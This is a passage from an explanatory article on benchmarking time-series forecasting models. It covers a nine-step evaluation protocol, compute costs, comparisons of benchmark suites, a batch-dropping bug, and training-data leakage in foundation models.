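1. **Choose everything before testing.** Put the test period last and select every setting on earlier data. Lago and colleagues found studies that drew test weeks at random from the data and trained on the rest, so the models could learn from days after the ones they forecast.
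2. **Give each model the same budget and report results by budget.** State the number of trials and the computing hours, publish the search spaces, and give results for a small budget as well as the full one.
3. **Tune the preprocessing.** Include the same external pipelines in every model's search, with "none" as an option for models that have their own. The search for Lago's neural network already counts the type of preprocessing among its 19 decisions.
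4. **Choose or average the windows for each model.** Tune the look-back window for every task, as Abdelmalak recommends. For the calibration window, select a length on validation data or average several, as long as every model gets the same opportunity.
5. **Refit as often as a real user would.** A day-ahead price model tested over a year needs 365 fits. Fitting it once and testing it for a year measures a procedure that few traders would use.
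6. **Include strong, simple baselines.** They need the same tuning as the new model, and an average of several new models should face an average of several baselines.
7. **Test for at least a year, on more than one market or dataset.** Many electricity studies test on four weeks, one for each season. Researchers can then pick weeks without price spikes, and even a randomly chosen week is a poor sample of a whole winter.
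8. **Use several random seeds.** Repeat the whole hyperparameter search and not only the final training run, because both depend on the seed.
9. **Report the cost.** Give the time needed to tune and to refit, and the hardware. Lago and colleagues suggest that a model that takes more than 30 minutes to an hour to refit is unlikely to suit spot markets. They expect a slow model to beat their neural network, while one that runs in seconds only has to beat their linear model, LEAR.

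Parameter count is a poor substitute for computing time in step 9. Ait Yahia and colleagues compared published parameter counts with the official code and found differences of up to a factor of 289. Some of these differences come only from counting conventions. The small model FITS, for example, has 840 or 1,680 parameters, depending on whether a complex number counts as one parameter or two.

Lago and colleagues end their guidelines with a 13-point checklist for reviewers. It contains steps 1, 5, 6, 7 and 9 and adds others, including open datasets and significance tests. It doesn't require equal tuning budgets, tuned preprocessing, a choice of calibration windows or several seeds. Two careful teams are most likely to differ on these choices, so two studies could both pass the checklist and still rank different models first.

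### Counting the training runs

Take a small study of four models on two electricity markets, with 40 trials per search, three repeated searches and one test year.

The searches need 4 × 2 × 40 × 3 = 960 training runs. Refitting the tuned model from each search every day of the test year takes 4 × 2 × 3 × 365 = 8,760 more. Reporting a second budget, such as the best configuration after 10 trials, needs no new search runs but can double the number of refits. The last column is based on three minutes per run on a single machine, since Lago's network takes two to five minutes to refit on a laptop.

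| Design | Search runs | Test refits | Total | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One budget, daily refits | 960 | 8,760 | 9,720 | 20 days |
| Two budgets, daily refits | 960 | 17,520 | 18,480 | 39 days |
| Two budgets, weekly refits | 960 | 2,544 | 3,504 | 7 days |
| Default settings, one fit per model and market | 0 | 8 | 8 | 24 minutes |

Linear models would take seconds per run, and several machines could share the work, so the real study would be faster. But the fair version still needs over a thousand times as many runs as the quick one, which helps to explain why so many papers copy their rivals' scores. Most of the computing time goes to refitting, so a team with little computing power would save more by refitting weekly than by cutting back the tuning searches, provided it checks on validation data that weekly refitting hardly changes the errors.

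### How the benchmark suites compare

Benchmark suites spare individual teams much of this work by running many models on the same data with the same code. One suite, *TFB* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2024), covers 8,068 single series and 25 datasets with several variables each. It includes statistical methods as well as neural networks, and its results support step 6. Vector autoregression, a linear model that forecasts each variable from past values of all the variables, had the lowest error of six models on NASDAQ stock data, at 0.462, against 0.567 for PatchTST. Linear regression was best on wind data, but on influenza data its error was 4.856, against 0.835 for PatchTST, so one simple baseline isn't enough.

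Qiu and colleagues also measured the effect of the bug that drops the last batch of test data. The ETTh2 test period has 2,880 hours, which gives 2,545 test forecasts at a horizon of 336 hours. FEDformer is a transformer that works on the frequencies in a series.

| Batch size | Forecasts dropped | PatchTST | DLinear | FEDformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.420 | 0.487 | 0.412 |
| 32 | 17 | 0.414 | 0.483 | 0.408 |
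| 64 | 49 | 0.400 | 0.473 | 0.402 |
| 128 | 113 | 0.375 | 0.454 | 0.392 |
| 512 | 497 | 0.348 | 0.425 | 0.374 |

FEDformer is more accurate on the full test period, but PatchTST has the lower reported error once the batch size reaches 64. With batches of 512, a bug makes the program skip the last fifth of the test forecasts, which are also the hardest. If all the results come from the same trained models, PatchTST's average error on those 497 forecasts is about 0.72 and FEDformer's about 0.57, so skipping them favors PatchTST. A bigger graphics card allows bigger batches, so better hardware alone could lower the reported error in a program with this bug.

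Other suites meet different parts of the protocol:

| Suite | What it does well | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| TFB | Statistical, machine-learning and neural models in one pipeline | Scaling is the only preprocessing |
| BasicTS+ | Sorts its datasets by type | No statistical models, about ten datasets, only scaling |
| GIFT-Eval | 23 test datasets and a separate pretraining collection | Only scaling |
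| ProbTS | Five seeds per experiment, short and long horizons | Normalization differs between groups of models |
| fev-bench | 100 tasks, 46 of them with extra inputs, and confidence intervals | Includes public competition data |

The entries on scaling come from *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?*. This paper has the opposite gap, since it tests 16 pipelines but does not tune the models. The normalization entry reflects a split between research communities. According to *ProbTS*, models for long-horizon point forecasts typically use reversible instance normalization, while short-term probabilistic models often divide by the mean.

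Many datasets also fail step 7. Ait Yahia and colleagues list the length and the usual split of the standard long-horizon datasets, from which the length of each test period follows:

| Dataset | Whole series | Test period |
|---|---|---|
| ETT (four datasets) | 20 months used | 4 months |
| Electricity | 3 years | 219 days |
| Traffic | 2 years | 146 days |
| Weather | 1 year | 73 days |
| Exchange rates | 7,588 days | about 1,500 days |

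Only the exchange-rate data has a test period longer than a year. A model that forecasts autumn weather badly could lead the Weather ranking if the 73 test days fell in another season. Pooling several datasets doesn't solve this, because the other test periods each cover only part of a year.

*fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) handles uncertainty better than most benchmarks. It reports win rates (the share of tasks on which one model beats another) and skill scores (the improvement over a baseline), both with confidence intervals. According to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the leaderboard had 29 methods in September 2026, led by TimesFM-3, two versions of Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and Toto-2.0. TabPFN-3.5 came sixth, in a run by its own developers with a context of 32,768 steps. The leaderboard therefore estimates something close to default performance, with defaults that the developers could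 choose. Shchur and Ansari also helped develop Chronos-2, which is a reason to look for confirmation of its score from a suite with no such connection, though it doesn't invalidate the score.

*Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (2026) examines the benchmark suites themselves. It keeps the methods, data, horizon and test period fixed, changes one evaluation choice at a time, and records how far the winner moves. It does this first on data from an online marketplace and then on public retail data. The procedure is available as a program, which suite organisers could run on their own leaderboards before publishing a ranking.

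### Test data in the training set

The nine steps assume that the model wasn't trained on data from the test period, which is hard to check for a foundation model. In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) distinguish direct leakage, where the training data included the test series itself, from indirect leakage, where it included a related series from the same period.

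Meyer and colleagues traced the datasets behind 22 foundation models and found that only 6% of the 401 datasets they identified had never been in any model's training data. The Australian Electricity Demand dataset was training data for Lag-Llama and Timer but a supposedly unseen test for Chronos and TimesFM. Comparing dataset names can miss such overlap, because one dataset of electricity customers appears in different collections as "Electricity", "ECL" and "ElectricityLoadDiagrams20112014". Benchmark suites can also share datasets. According to *Falcon-X* (2026), fev-bench takes some of its tasks from GIFT-Eval and many from public competitions, including energy contests held in 2012, 2014 and 2017.

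Estimates of the effect of leakage vary widely. The GIFT-Eval team compared the original Moirai, whose training data included 0.1% of the test data, with a version trained on a new collection without the overlap. In Meyer's summary of the affected datasets, the original's percentage error was on average 4 points lower for the small model, 13 for the medium one and 34 for the largest. Six of the 36 pairs of figures in that summary appear twice, under different datasets, but counting them once only lowers the 34-point average to 32. A larger problem is that the two training collections differed in more than the leaked data, so leakage may not explain the whole gap.

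Meyer and colleagues also describe an experiment with public transport in Madrid that isolates indirect leakage. A model forecast metro passenger numbers without having seen any metro data. Its MAE was 439 when its training data for buses, trains and roads stopped before the test period, and 248, or 43% lower, when those data continued through it.

In their own experiment, they hid the leak among unrelated series. They trained a small transformer on 484 series, seven of them stock indices, and had it forecast the S&P 500 through the crash of early 2020. When the training data for the seven indices included 2020, the MAE up to the start of May was 190 instead of 217, and the model with the leak won in eight of ten runs. From May on, the two models did equally well. The difference before May is about three standard errors, but all ten runs forecast the same crash, so the experiment doesn't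 show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

The most careful measurement of pretraining contamination in a published foundation model found a small effect. In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) compared 299 stretches of daily rainfall from the training files of Chronos with 300 from nearby gauges that weren't in those files. They scored the model by cross-entropy, which is lower when the model gave a higher probability to what happened. The stretches from the training files were slightly harder to forecast. After adjusting for this, Yang and colleagues put the advantage from being in the training data at no more than 5.2%, or 5.7% if they treated neighbouring gauges as a group.

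They then planted copies of series in the training data to find how many times a series must appear before a model forecasts it noticeably better. For most models it took between 8 and 80 copies, while Moirai showed no effect even after 320. They estimate that each day of the rainfall records appeared only about once in Chronos's original training, which probably explains the small effect. A model trained repeatedly on a small collection could memorise much more, and the results cover only one family of models and one kind of data. Where the leading models are close, even a 5% advantage could decide their order.

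Meyer and colleagues propose two requirements. Benchmark organisers must supply test data that no model could have seen, because developers should be free to train on any data. The test period must also begin after the latest training date of any model compared. TimesX, the benchmark in *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026), follows the second rule by recommending only tasks dated after a model's cutoff. Its developers also compared results before and after June 2024, the cutoff of two language models in the test. The results of two forecasting foundation models whose training data included neither period changed by less than 2%, which suggests that the periods were about equally difficult. *It's TIME* (2026) offers newly collected datasets for testing foundation models without any fitting.

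Testing models only on data from after their training period conflicts with using a year-long test period. If the newest model in a comparison has training data up to June 2026, its test year ends in June 2027, and by then its developers will probably have replaced it. Researchers can either rank older models over a full year or rank current ones over a few months. If they choose the shorter period, they should update the ranking as data arrive and report its remaining uncertainty. Models trained only on artificial series avoid this conflict.

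### What error rankings leave out

Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto go further and question whether methods should be ranked by average error. In a typical results table that they reproduce, three recent methods have MSEs of 0.311, 0.312 and 0.312 on the same task. They propose judging forecasts by their error, by whether they preserve the trend and seasonality of the series, and by how useful they are for a decision. They also want researchers to show the errors of individual test forecasts, so that readers can see when a model fails.

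In the rainfall study, the error measure MASE was almost uninformative. About 73% of the days were dry, so the models' median forecast was zero rain on most days. Forecasting zero for every day gave a MASE of 0.6398, the same as a Chronos model with 46 million parameters. The smallest Chronos model scored exactly the same as the larger ones on at least 97% of the test stretches. Yang and colleagues recommend checking that a measure changes when the model does.

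Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto suggest, less convincingly, that a model may smooth over outliers by design and have a higher MSE as a result. But an unpredictable outlier adds the same amount to every model's expected error, and the forecast with the lowest expected MSE smooths it over too. Smoothing reduces accuracy only if the irregularity was partly predictable. The two researchers also report no experiment in which their criteria lead to a better choice of model. Extra measures can make cherry-picking easier, because a model with a higher error may score better on trend or seasonality.

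Usefulness for a decision is the strongest of the criteria, since the user can often state it in money. The battery simulations with electricity prices showed that ranking models by profit can change their order, and that the result depends on the trading strategy. Researchers who rank by profit should therefore fix the strategy before the test and tune every model for profit. Otherwise, the ranking may favour a model that happened to be tuned for something closer to profit than its rivals were.
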